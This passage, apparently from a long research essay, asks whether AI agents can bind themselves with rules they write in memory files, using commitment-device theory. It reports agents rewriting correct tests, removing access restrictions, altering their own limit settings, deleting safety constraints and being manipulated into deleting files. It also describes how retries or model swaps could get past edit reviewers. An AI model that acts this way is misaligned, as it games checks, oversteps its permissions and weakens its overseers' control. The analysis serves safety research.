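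Each combination of model, severity level and order of presentation produced one set of choices, for 60 sets in all. In 36 of them, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking of the seven principles, whereas coin flips would produce a consistent ranking about once in 400 attempts. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. But the model followed its ranking at least 90 percent of the time on every pair in only eight of the 60 sets. Reversing the order of the descriptions changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one, a model from xAI, Grok's developer, moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad.

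Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted any mixture of rankings. This seems to contradict Chawla and colleagues, whose mixture is a special case of the one tested here. The strictness of the test may explain part of the difference. If a model picks A over B 99 percent of the time and B over C 99 percent of the time, a mixture of rankings requires it to pick A over C at least 98 percent of the time. A model that does so only 90 percent of the time fails the test, even though its majority choices are consistent.

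Averaging may explain some of the rest. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over severity levels and orders, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets. Pooled answers can therefore look more orderly than the choices a user would receive, which is also a reason for caution about mixtures fitted to pooled data.

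### From small models to the strongest ones

Sensitivity to wording and order is the best established of the four kinds. It appears in small open models and in commercial ones up to at least GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Random variation is also well documented, but on the framing questions it was much smaller. Structured cycles are well established in open models of 7 to 35 billion parameters, especially on moral questions. They seem rarer in larger models, though newer models do not always have fewer. Qwen 3.6 35B, the largest model that Chawla and colleagues tested, made choices that nearly fit a single ranking on city populations but had some of the largest violations on the car dilemmas.

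*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests some of the most capable models in these experiments. Its six models include Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model read a description of a person's tastes and estimated what that person would pay for a particular flight, apartment or hotel room. Separately, it estimated how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. No model's answers all fitted a single set of dollar values. Claude Opus 4.8's answers to the two kinds of question clearly favored opposite offers in six of 48 comparisons, and GPT-5.5's did so in one of 48. So these models were less consistent about how much better an option was than about which was better. They were estimating someone else's preferences, however, and may behave differently when choosing for themselves.

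The results on small models therefore show what can go wrong in a stronger model, but not how often. Several experiments also turned reasoning off, while agents often reason before they act. If the results for the GPT-5.4 family are typical, the choices of agents that reason probably form cycles less often than these experiments reported. Reasoning may help less with framing, which affected GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both designed to reason, about a third of the time.

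The evidence is weakest for reversals between occasions, although these matter most for an agent that works in separate sessions. Song and colleagues ran each trial without memory of the others and proposed that future work test choices over a longer history. Ford and colleagues also left earlier questions and answers out of each prompt. An agent with a memory file has a history that includes its own notes, and those notes could either keep its choices steady or change them.

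## What a commitment device is

A note can keep an agent's choices steady only if it works when the agent would otherwise choose something else. Economists and philosophers have studied this problem in people since the 1950s, and their favorite example comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to add more rope if he begs them to let him go.

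### Plans that their makers will not follow

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who makes the best possible spending plan today will still want to follow it later. Even if their future tastes and means turn out exactly as expected, they will usually abandon the plan if pleasures count for more when they are near. Someone who looks forward to champagne on September 26 because it is their birthday may value the date equally from any distance, but if it matters more as it approaches, a plan made in January will look wrong in September. Strotz showed that this conflict disappears only when the person discounts the future at a constant rate. Such a person will divide money between 1957 and 1958 the same way whether they decide in 1956 or in 1957.

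According to Strotz, a person who foresees the conflict can precommit, "either irrevocably or by contriving a penalty" for misbehaving later. Strotz did this by choosing to receive his annual salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest from being paid sooner. Otherwise, the person can plan consistently by rejecting every plan they would not carry out and choosing the best of the rest.

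Most changes of preference don't call for such measures. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) gives the example of a traveler who expects to want to watch a late movie. The traveler would normally book a hotel room with a television, but one who wishes not to watch the movie asks for a room without one. Schelling describes such a person as acting like several selves who take turns in command and care what the others do. These selves find it hard to bargain because they are never present at the same time, and much the same is true of a language-model agent's sessions. Schelling also expected such a person's choices to be intransitive and unstable over short periods, as language models' choices often are.

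The philosopher Jon Elster gave a stricter definition in his book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. As Verbeek (2007) explains it in *Rational Self-Commitment*, an agent commits itself by acting now to remove some of its later options. Removing them must also be easier than doing the right thing later with those options still open. In Verbeek's example, Ulysses is an office worker whose friends drink at a bar called the Sirens, and he can commit himself to an evening at home by taking another street.

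### Hard and soft devices

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, call a commitment device hard if it removes options, as when an invading army burns its own boats, and soft if it changes the incentives. Taking another street to avoid a bar is a hard device, while a fine for entering the bar is a soft one. Strotz made the same distinction between irrevocable arrangements and penalties.

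Other economists use "hard" and "soft" differently. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) defines a hard commitment as one that carries a large economic penalty or reward, and a soft commitment as one with mainly psychological costs. One of its examples is a runner who signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks any part of a ten-mile training run. That contract is hard by this definition but soft by Dafoe's, because she can still walk and pay.

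Everyday devices are often soft in Dafoe's sense. Schelling (1980), in *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, mentions putting the alarm clock across the room, so that the sleeper has to walk over and turn it off before going back to sleep. For a coding agent, a hook that blocks every delete command is a hard device while it stays in place. Requiring the agent to justify each deletion in writing beforehand is a soft device, which works only if the agent gives some weight to the extra effort.

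### A worked example

The usual model of this conflict, which Bryan and colleagues trace to Phelps and Pollak and to Laibson, has a parameter β for present bias. In a simple version, an agent values a series of rewards as

V = (reward now) + β × (sum of all later rewards)

If β is 1, the agent treats all dates alike. If β is 0.5, it counts every future reward at half its size, however far away it is. Suppose an agent with β = 0.5 can choose a reward of 6 at time 1 or 10 at time 2.

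| When the agent compares them | Taking 6 at time 1 | Waiting for 10 at time 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time 0 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Time 1 | 6 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

At time 0 the agent prefers to wait. At time 1 it prefers to take the 6, although it has learned nothing new. A hard commitment device would remove the option of taking the 6. At time 0 the agent would give up as much as 2 for such a device, because it values waiting at 5 and taking the 6 at 3.

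A soft device attaches a penalty p to taking the 6. At time 1 the agent compares 6 − p with 5, so the penalty deters the agent only if it is more than 1. With a penalty of 0.7, the agent still takes the 6 and ends up with 5.3, less than the 6 it would get without the device. This could easily happen to an agent that underestimates its own bias. If it believes its β is 0.55, it predicts that waiting will seem worth 5.5 at time 1 and expects a penalty of 0.7 to be enough. If the penalty comes at time 2 instead, it has to be more than 2, because at time 1 the agent counts it at half its size.

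Soft devices do better when circumstances change. Suppose the later reward unexpectedly falls from 10 to 2. A hard device leaves the agent with 2, but an agent facing a penalty of 1.5 can take the earlier reward of 6 and keep 4.5 after the penalty. Strotz thought this kind of uncertainty was why people don't precommit more often, since they will also give something up to keep their options open.

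Language models may not be impatient in this way, but similar arithmetic applies to any preference reversal an agent can foresee. If a model normally prefers library C but rates library B one point higher whenever a user mentions speed, the penalty for switching must exceed one point to keep the model using C.

### Commitment without penalties

Ropes and fines constrain an agent from outside. *Ulysses' will* counts using them as self-control but not as willpower. People also seem to bind themselves just by deciding to do something. A rule in a memory file is more like such a decision than like a rope if no hook enforces it.

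Elster doubted that a decision alone is enough to keep Ulysses out of the bar. He held that preferring something just means choosing it when given the choice, so if Ulysses comes to prefer going in, he will go in unless something stops him. Verbeek objects that, on this view, the decision does nothing to justify what Ulysses does next. Scott Shapiro proposed instead that once Ulysses has genuinely decided, going in is no longer available to him. Verbeek rejects this too, because it would make deciding a cure for all weakness of will and imply that anyone who went in had never really decided.

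Verbeek prefers Michael Bratman's account, in which intentions bind by settling deliberation. People have limited time and attention, so they answer some questions early and then build on the answers. A professor who has decided to attend a conference starts considering how to travel and no longer treats a faculty meeting at the same hour as an option, even though going to it is still possible. This works only if people do not reopen their plans without new information. In the worked example, an agent with a settled intention to wait would not compare 6 with 5 at time 1.

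Verbeek argues that Ulysses's earlier judgment should prevail because he has reason to distrust the judgment he will make outside the bar. By contrast, an 11-year-old boy who finds girls yucky, and expects to change his mind in a few years, has no reason to bind his older self. The same test applies to an agent that chose library C on Monday. A rule against switching makes sense if the agent expects later contexts to mislead it, but not if it expects them to contain better information.

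Richard Holton applies a similar idea to resolutions, which are intentions people form to resist inclinations they expect to have. A smoker who resolves to quit has already taken cravings into account, so having one is not a reason to reconsider. For Holton, weakness of will is giving up a resolution too readily. A resolution therefore depends on a tendency not to reconsider it. A language model that rereads its rule with each new request may lack that tendency unless it was trained to have it.

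George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, explains willpower as the use of personal rules, under which a person treats each choice as a precedent for similar choices later. Suppose the agent in the example faces the same choice again at times 3 and 4, and believes that it will do then whatever it does now. At time 1, taking the early reward on both occasions is worth 6 + 3 = 9, and waiting on both is worth 5 + 5 = 10. The agent now prefers to wait, without any penalty. But if it thinks it can take the 6 now and wait next time, that plan is worth 6 + 5 = 11, so the agent breaks the rule. A personal rule therefore depends on the agent believing that one exception will lead to others.

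Strotz's consistent planner foresees that it will take the 6 and plans around that. In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, the agent instead adopts the plan of waiting because it is the best plan at time 0, and carries it out for that reason, even though its preferences at time 1 would otherwise favor the 6. It gets the 10 without using a commitment device, but this requires the agent at time 1 to treat the earlier plan as a reason to act against what it would now prefer.

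### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) presents a case that tests whether a decision alone can bind an agent later. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, but you may not use penalties, hypnosis or similar tricks to form the intention.

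By the afternoon, you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill for a day. You can see this at midnight, so you expect not to drink it and therefore do not intend to. Repeating "I will drink that toxin" to yourself does not help. Kavka concluded that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely, though not universally, agree that an ordinary rational agent could not form the intention just by deciding to.

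A defender of resolute choice can reply that the best available plan is to intend to drink and then drink, since a million dollars and a day of illness is better than neither. In *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, Mele (1996) criticizes responses by McClennen and David Gauthier that connect rationally forming the intention with rationally acting on it. The main disagreement is over whether a plan's benefits can still be a reason to carry it out once the agent has received them.

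The puzzle is less damaging to resolutions against temptation, because waiting for the 10 brings a larger reward, while drinking the toxin brings none. Bratman used this difference by asking how the agent would feel at the end. Someone who waited for the 10 would be glad they did, but someone who drank the toxin would wish they hadn't. So the puzzle is most damaging to decisions whose only benefit comes from having made them.

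Writing "I will drink the toxin" in a memory file is much easier for an agent than forming the intention to drink, and is weaker evidence that it will drink in the afternoon. But if a later session reads the line and obeys it, the agent will drink, whatever the earlier session expected. The effect of a written rule therefore depends largely on how the later session treats it. Kavka allowed for one kind of person who could win the money by making a promise to themselves, someone who takes pride in never releasing themselves from such promises. A model trained to be that strict about its own notes might win it too.

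### Commitments that others can believe

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that reneging is impossible or significantly costly. This fits Dafoe and colleagues' account of commitment devices, which includes both hard and soft ones. Both focus mainly on agents that deal with one another. Bryan and colleagues, by contrast, exclude arrangements people make to influence others. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) discusses a similar distinction between strategic and nonstrategic precommitment.

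Dafoe and colleagues illustrate strategic commitment with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. Now suppose the first agent can commit to cooperating if and only if the second does. The second agent then gets 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates.

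This works only if the second agent believes the commitment. Hammond and colleagues call a commitment credible when other actors believe that its maker will follow through. A commitment can be credible without being binding, as a successful bluff is, or the reverse. Ulysses' ropes hold him whether or not the Sirens believe in them, but a threat of retaliation deters only those who believe it.

A memory file is fairly weak evidence that an agent will keep a commitment. An agent could show a trading partner a line such as "cooperate with anyone who cooperates," but the partner cannot tell from the text whether the model acts on it or whether the agent will delete it after the meeting. Dafoe and colleagues list stronger ways to make a commitment credible, including reputation, enforceable contracts, delegation to a trusted authority, and tamper-resistant hardware. These have their own dangers.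 Hammond and colleagues cite the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, built to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Automation made the threat believable but left little chance of stopping a mistaken launch.

### Reminders, facts, plans and habits

Many notes that look like commitments serve other purposes. One way to tell which ones are commitments is to ask what would make the agent follow a note if it later preferred to do something else.

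| Sample note | Kind | What holds the agent to it |
|---|---|---|
| "Remember to restart the server after the update." | Reminder | Nothing |
| "The tests read data from the old fixtures folder." | Information | Nothing, though the fact may still count as a reason |
| "Move the database on Tuesday, then update the documentation." | Plan | Reluctance to reopen a settled question without new information |
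| "I usually run the tests before saving a change." | Habit | The habit, which would exist without the note |
| "Don't remove library C without the user's approval. A hook blocks the command." | Commitment | The hook |

A reminder helps an agent that already wants to do something but might forget. Schelling's example is a string tied around a finger, which works the same way on one's own finger as on someone else's. The note about running the tests only describes a tendency. If that tendency comes from the model's weights, deleting the note will not remove it.

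Whether a note is a reminder or an attempt at commitment depends on what the model is already inclined to do, not on the note's wording. "Always ask before deleting files" is a reminder if the model is inclined to ask anyway, but an attempt at commitment if it is inclined to delete without asking. Bryan and colleagues make a similar point about people. A shopper may buy in bulk to save trips to the store or to stick to a plan, and only the motive distinguishes the two cases.

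Bryan and colleagues also describe a separate savings account labeled "Hawaiian Vacation," which closely resembles a line in a memory file. The owner can withdraw the money at any time, so the label at most makes doing so feel slightly worse. They thought such commitments were more common than those with real penalties, but found little satisfactory theory of why they work, and in particular of why people take their own nonbinding labels seriously.

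### Four conditions for a self-written rule

For a rule that an agent has written to commit it to a course of action, four things have to be true:

1. The rule is present when the agent makes the choice.
2. The rule still means what it meant when the agent wrote it.
3. The rule moves the choice, so that the agent acts differently than it would have without the rule.
4. The agent cannot freely revoke the rule.

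Ulysses' ropes meet all four conditions: they are around him when the song begins, they stay as tight as they were tied, they keep him on the ship, and he can't untie them. A written rule can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the others. Even a well-worded rule may be absent when the agent needs it if it falls past Claude Code's loading limit. "Ask before deleting files" could pass through several summaries and become "be careful when deleting files," which permits what the original ruled out. A rule can also be present and intact but too weak, like the penalty of 0.7 in the worked example. If the model would have asked anyway, the rule did not change its choice, though it may on another occasion.

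Promises to oneself usually fail the fourth condition. Schelling points out that the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. Someone who promises himself never to smoke both makes and receives the promise, so he can release himself whenever he wants a cigarette. Schelling says this is why the law will not enforce a promise to oneself.

A revocable rule can meet this condition, but only if the agent loses enough by revoking it. Suppose the agent in the worked example faces a penalty of 2 for taking the early reward, but can cancel the penalty by giving up 0.3. At time 1 it compares 6 − 0.3 = 5.7 with 5, cancels the penalty and takes the 6. If r is the amount the agent loses by revoking the device, the device holds only when p and r are both greater than the gap of 1. For an agent that can delete a line from its memory file, r may be close to zero.

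## Whether an agent can be bound by a note it can erase

If an agent can delete a line from its memory file at almost no cost, it is hard to see how the line could hold the agent to anything. A skeptic might put the argument in four steps:

1. The agent can delete the rule.
2. Deleting it is free.
3. So the rule constrains the agent only while the agent wants it to.
4. So the rule adds nothing to what the agent wants at the time.

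"Wants" here means only what the agent is disposed to choose, given everything in its context. The argument works well against many human resolutions but is weaker against a language model's notes, mainly because of the fourth step.

### Is deletion free?

The argument's first step is true of many agents. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested a group of OpenClaw agents that could edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. The argument does not apply to a rule that the harness prevents the agent from changing.

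Deletion takes a single tool call, so the second step is nearly true as well. But deleting a rule from a file does not remove it from the current session. Hermes, for example, keeps using its snapshot from the start of the session. Ash, an agent in the *Agents of Chaos* study, removed a researcher's name from its memory files after the researcher complained, but its context still contained the whole conversation. An agent that deletes a rule to break it immediately will usually still have the rule in its context when it does so.

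Rules also stay in place by default. To delete one, an agent has to think of doing so while working on something else, and it may have no record of a reason to. Suppose an agent writes "stay with library C" in Monday's session. In Wednesday's session, it struggles with C for an hour but doesn't record the trouble. In Thursday's session, its context contains the rule but not the evidence against it. The agents in the island experiment rarely deleted anything they had written, which is consistent with this explanation.

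So the third step is too strong. A rule lasts until some session both has a motive to delete it and thinks of doing so. But a deletion is probably permanent, because later sessions will have no record of the rule. If each session has a 1 percent chance of deleting a rule, the rule has about a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred sessions.

### A person who forgets each day

Suppose Nora forgets each day's events overnight, though her character and skills stay the same. Her brother Paul has borrowed money from her five times and never repaid it. On Monday evening she writes "Don't lend Paul money" in a notebook by her bed. On Tuesday Paul tells her a sad story and asks for another loan. Nora could tear out the page, but she doesn't remember the earlier loans, so the page is her only evidence against his story, and she may well refuse him.

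*OpenLife* (2026) describes an agent that wrote to its later sessions in much the same way. The agent rewrote its SOUL file around a message telling "the next self who wakes up" where to start reading.

The skeptic can answer that Nora cared about her savings on Monday and still does on Tuesday. The note gave her information, and she acted on it because of that concern. If she had wanted to help Paul even without ever getting the money back, the note would not have stopped her.

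A language model has fewer settled preferences than a person does. Its weights stay fixed, but its choices often depend on wording and context. When it has no firm preference between two software libraries, a note favoring one partly creates the preference rather than just informing one it already had.

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, makes a similar contrast. People can describe themselves as different without becoming different, but a self-description that an agent loads into every interaction can work like a constitution. In a small experiment, Tallam took an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, whose self-description was of a careful agent alert to uncertainty, and changed the description to that of a brief and decisive one. The agent answered five ambiguous questions, such as whether to approve a vendor's contract, and another model rated how strongly the answers showed the new style.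 The rating rose from 2 to 7.

A model's own earlier text can affect its later answers even when that text adds no facts. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) tested 22 open-weight models on related questions, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. The researchers changed one token at a time and found that a model's first answer causally affected its next one. Suppressing one direction in the model's internal activity removed the effect, usually with little harm to its general abilities. Sometimes the earlier answer made the model less likely to agree with it, and this happened on more of the questions after instruction tuning.

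The most relevant evidence comes from notes that agents wrote themselves, which clearly led them to act differently than they otherwise would have. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 repaired ten outdated software tests and wrote a note advising itself to apply the same fix every time. It later encountered a faulty fraud check whose test was correct. With any of six such notes in its context, the agent rewrote the correct test. Without memory, it left the test's expected values alone in all 12 sessions. Claude Opus 4.7 did something similar with a broken permission check, even though it had noticed the bug.

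The effect can remove an agent's motive to delete a note. Suppose the earlier model, which rates library B one point above library C when a user mentions speed, has a note that raises C's rating by 1.5 points. The harness loads the note before the model decides anything, so the note already affects the model's ratings when the model considers deleting it. The model now rates C half a point above B and has no motive to delete the note. If the note raised C's rating by only 0.6 points, B would still lead by 0.4, and the agent would have a motive to delete or ignore the note.

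The skeptic may reply that the note persuades the agent rather than binding it, because it removes the wish to escape the rule, whereas Ulysses' ropes hold him even while he begs for release. That is fair, and it means the note does not strictly meet the condition that the agent cannot freely revoke the rule. But in making this reply, the skeptic concedes that the fourth step is false, since the note has changed what the agent wants. The skeptic can still say that the note holds only as long as nothing else in the context outweighs it, and a long complaint from a user might.

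### A rule with no reason attached

Suppose a user asks an agent to speed up a program. The agent judges that library B would work best, but its memory file contains the line "Never use library B," with no date, author or reason. Should the agent delete the line?

The missing reason is not a good reason to delete the rule, because the line may record a problem that the agent cannot see in the current session. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that it does, and that repeating the problem would cause a loss of 10. If the rule is obsolete, following it causes a loss of 4 from slower work. The expected loss is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 from keeping the rule and 0.7 × 10 = 7 from deleting it. Deleting it is better only if the chance of a real problem is below about 29 percent.

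A stated reason would let the agent check whether a rule still applies. If the line added that B corrupts files on the old server, the agent could find out whether anyone still uses that server. Giving reasons should therefore make sound rules harder to dismiss and obsolete ones easier. Leaving the reason out might work better if the goal is to bind later sessions regardless of the facts.

The agent may also be unable to tell who wrote the rule. Nora can recognize her own handwriting, but *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) points out that people, the agent itself and other processes may all write to an agent's files. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun, which published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. Its SOUL.md contained the line "Don't stand down," and its operator did not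 know when that line had been added or changed. The blogger thought it most likely that the operator had written some of the file and the agent had edited it, but could not be sure, and a new session of the agent would not have known either.

### Getting around a rule without deleting it

An agent can also break a rule without deleting it. Ash announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times but kept responding whenever someone new addressed it. It could not mute incoming messages, so the announcement did not prevent the next reply.

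An agent can also follow the wording of a rule and miss its purpose. In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, Hossain and Mahmud (2026) studied an agent that could change its own configuration, including settings that defined its limits, such as which folders it could write to and who could send it messages. They gave it ordinary requests. Half named a protected setting, and the rest only described a goal that changing the setting would achieve. They also tried adding prohibitions to the prompt. The table shows in how many cases GPT-5.6 Luna saved a prohibited change.

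| Prohibition in the prompt | Request named the setting | Request described a goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| Named the protected settings | 0 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Described the forbidden effects | 19 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Did both | 1 of 18 | 3 of 18 |

Each prohibition worked only against requests phrased in similar terms, and combining them still left some gaps. There were only six different requests of each type, and every request gave the agent general permission to change its settings, so the results don't estimate how often agents do this in normal use. The researchers wrote the prohibitions, not the agent, but there is no obvious reason an agent's own wording would cover more cases.

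In one request, the user wanted to reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi network. The easiest way was for the agent to open itself to other machines on the network, and without a prohibition it did so in five of six attempts. Hossain and Mahmud describe such changes as compliance rather than initiative. An agent with no inclination against a limit may therefore undo it simply because doing so is a step in the user's task.

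### Rules that protect other rules

An agent could try to protect its rule about deleting files by adding a second rule, "Don't change the rule about deleting files." But it can delete the second rule too. A third rule protecting the second would have the same problem, and so would any rule added after that.

OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* asks the agent to tell the user if it changes the file. That request is itself a line in the file, just above the statement that the file is the agent's to evolve. An agent could remove the request in the same edit as any other change, and in later sessions it would find no instruction to report the change.

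The rule "Do not change any line in this file, including this one" forbids its own deletion, so it seems to end the regress in which each rule needs another to protect it. But it still works only if the agent follows it when deciding whether to delete it, and once the agent deletes it, no rule against changing the file remains.

A longer chain of rules does not help either. The agent can erase the last rule, which nothing protects, and then work back to the first. Like canceling the penalty in the earlier example, this takes almost no effort.

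The protection has to come from something other than more editable text. A harness might block the edit, or developers might train the model to be reluctant to change its rules. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) suggests that training can produce a fairly specific reluctance. In the study, models were trained to identify with one thing, such as their weights, their goal or their preferences. Models trained to identify with their preferences became 24 percentage points more likely to reject an operation that would end those preferences. The corresponding increase for goals was 8 points. The models did not become more resistant to change in general, and in 14 of 20 comparisons they rejected changes to other attributes less often than before.

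### How agents edit their own rules

*How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (Agents of Chaos, 2026) counts 707 edits to text files by three agents in Shapira and colleagues' study, Ash, Doug and Mira, in 335 sessions over 22 days. Only 71 of the edits, about 10 percent, were to MEMORY.md. The agents also wrote research essays, daily logs, task systems and campaign material for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Ash's analysis of Moltbook ran to 13,000 words. About 77 of the edits came from the sessions behind the study's case reports. The totals combine additions, rewrites and deletions, so they show how active the agents were but not how often they revoked a rule.

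The evidence from individual cases is mixed. When a researcher pressed Ash to delete the whole MEMORY.md file, Ash first offered to do so, then refused and stuck to its refusal. But when someone changed their display name to the owner's and opened a new private channel, Ash deleted its memory and configuration files on request. It had spotted the same trick in the original channel, where the earlier conversation was in its context. Doug and Mira agreed on a more cautious policy toward suspicious requests without anyone telling them to.

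In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts in 54 runs. Each run began with an empty prompt, and the model could keep revising it or declare itself finished. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always declared themselves finished, and Opus usually did so within three revisions. GPT-4o did so in only 11 percent of its runs, and one run that Stroganov extended by hand reached 101 revisions. The prompts kept a shared core of values, including honesty and curiosity, while much of the vocabulary changed.

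So a model that is free to rewrite its instructions does not necessarily discard them. But Stroganov detected values by looking for families of related words, so a prompt that changed from "always be honest" to "be honest when it helps" would still count as containing honesty. The experiment also measured the prompts' contents, not the models' behavior, and it gave the models little reason to abandon their rules. Each model left its successor a message explaining its changes, so the experiment did not compare explained rules with unexplained ones.

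*MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) put more pressure on the rules by placing 25 agents in a desert where they needed water to survive. Each agent had a fixed profile that listed its moral boundaries, and a copy it could edit. The simulation did not enforce the boundaries. In nine pilot runs, the agents added 111 boundaries, many of them about self-deception, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." In the three runs the paper breaks down, no group of agents ended with fewer boundaries than it started with, even when water was scarcest.

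In a second, shorter study, agents revised the profile in only eight of 75 agent histories. Agents could revise only after storing enough important memories, and some died first, so the low count does not by itself show strong inertia. When the researchers made revision easiest, five of 25 agents revised their profiles, compared with one of 25 when it was hardest. All the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and they always had the original profile in view, which may have discouraged deletions.

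More worryingly, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) mentions early experiments in which agents deleted their own safety constraints to run faster, but it does not report how often this happened.

### An experiment that would test self-revocation

None of these studies is a controlled test of whether agents revoke rules they wrote themselves, and none compares rules with and without stated reasons. An experiment to test both could start with an agent that makes a mistake, receives a complaint and writes a rule. The researchers would copy its memory file into many new sessions with a task that makes the rule inconvenient. Some copies would include a reason for the rule, and in half of those the reason would no longer apply. One comparison group would have no rule, and another would have the rule in a file the agent could not edit.

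The researchers would record whether each agent followed the rule, deleted it, weakened it, ignored it or asked the user. They would count attempted and successful edits separately, as Hossain and Mahmud did. Unrelated notes in the same file would show how much the agent deletes when it is only tidying up.

The skeptic predicts that agents with an erasable rule will delete or disregard it, and so behave just like agents with no rule. If they comply more often than agents with no rule, the rule has affected their choices even though they could erase it. Comparison with the group whose file is protected would show how much the freedom to erase reduces compliance. If reasons work as the library example suggests, agents should delete fewer rules whose reasons still hold and more whose reasons have expired. Reliably distinguishing a deletion rate of 20 percent from one of 30 percent would take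 about 300 sessions per group, which is affordable for short tasks.

### Why revocation should often be easy

A rule that an agent cannot revoke is only as good as the judgment behind it. In another case from *The Memory Trap*, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a note after deleting a scratch file. In a later session with that note, it removed an access restriction without asking, which exposed confidential case files to every reader on the account. It acted unsafely in all ten sessions with the note. Even a rule that was right at first can become harmful. UT Austin's *Repository memory* warns that a note misdirects work if it remains after its cause is gone.

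Rules can also come from the wrong person. One researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and keep a link to it in its memory file. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added a list of banned members, and Ash removed them from the server. If Ash had followed its stored rules more strictly, this attack would have been even harder to stop.

The people responsible for an agent need to be able to change its rules, whether or not the agent can. After the agent Ash had spent over an hour promising an upset researcher that it would leave the server, its owner told it that the server was Ash's, and Ash immediately agreed to stay. Whether an owner may release an agent from a promise to someone else is a separate question, and *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) is about who has the standing to do so in group chats. *Ouroboros* (2026), a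 self-modifying coding agent, cannot delete its five core principles, but its operator can always shut it down, roll it back or replace it.

Revoking a rule can leave everything around it intact. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) uses an editor that deletes the smallest unsafe part of a stored skill, or narrows a general rule to the task it came from. The note about repairing tests could then apply only to outdated tests.

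But removing a rule's text may not remove its effects. In another part of Tallam's experiment, the agent stored memories while using the decisive self-description, and Tallam then restored the original description. The decisiveness rating, which had risen from 2 to 7, fell only to 5.4, so 68 percent of the increase remained. This was a small test on one model, but it suggests that whoever revokes a rule should also check the notes the agent wrote while following it.

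## Rules an agent cannot revoke alone

An agent that can erase its own rule loses almost nothing by doing so, as when it gave up 0.3 to cancel a penalty and gained 1. If the agent needs someone else's consent, it has to persuade or deceive them first, and it may fail. The other party may control the rule's text, as a reviewer of edits does, or may be the person the agent made a promise to.

### A constitution with a protected core

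The agent in *Ouroboros* cannot delete its five core principles, but it can change most other things about itself. One of the principles permits it to rewrite its own code, prompts and self-description. The software rereads the constitution containing these principles from disk on every pass through a task and puts all of it into the context, so no length limit can cut off a principle.

The agent must submit an edit to change its own code. The software runs fixed checks, takes a fingerprint of the edit and sends it to a panel of language models for review. It takes the fingerprint again before accepting the edit, so the agent cannot get approval for one change and install another. The owner picks one of three modes. The first blocks all edits to the agent's code, the second allows ordinary edits but protects the files that govern the agent, and the third allows edits to those files too if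 they pass review.

The developers have run one such agent, called Hope, since February 2026. In 161 days it made 1,522 reviewed attempts to edit itself, and the panel recently blocked 63.5 percent of attempts. An agent can try again after being blocked. Suppose each attempt to cancel the penalty lowers the agent's payoff by 0.3 and has a 36.5 percent chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. The agent needs 2.7 attempts on average, which lower its payoff by 0.82, less than the 1 it gains by succeeding. Review would deter this agent only if fewer than 30 percent of its attempts got through. Real reviewers would probably keep rejecting the same bad edit, and Hope's block rate covers every kind of edit, including bug fixes. But the reviewers are language models, and the developers warn that they may share the agent's blind spots.

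Locking the text also does not control which model reads it. In the formula y = π(x, M), the lock protects part of M, but an agent that can choose its own model can replace π. It could keep every word of its constitution and switch to a model that follows them less strictly. In Ouroboros, a change of model therefore counts as a configuration change that needs an audit.

### A guardian for self-edits

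Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Exo*, protect much less of what the agent is told and more of the record of what it did. They divide the harness into two layers. The agent can edit the upper layer, which starts at about 1,000 lines of code and includes its prompts, its tools, its use of memory and its method for deciding what to edit next. The lower layer, about 20,000 lines, is off limits. It keeps a history to which the agent can add but from which it cannot delete, and it contains a guardian, a program that decides whether a new version of the upper layer takes effect:

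Eₜ₊₁ = E′ if G(sₜ, E′) = 1; otherwise Eₜ₊₁ = Eₜ

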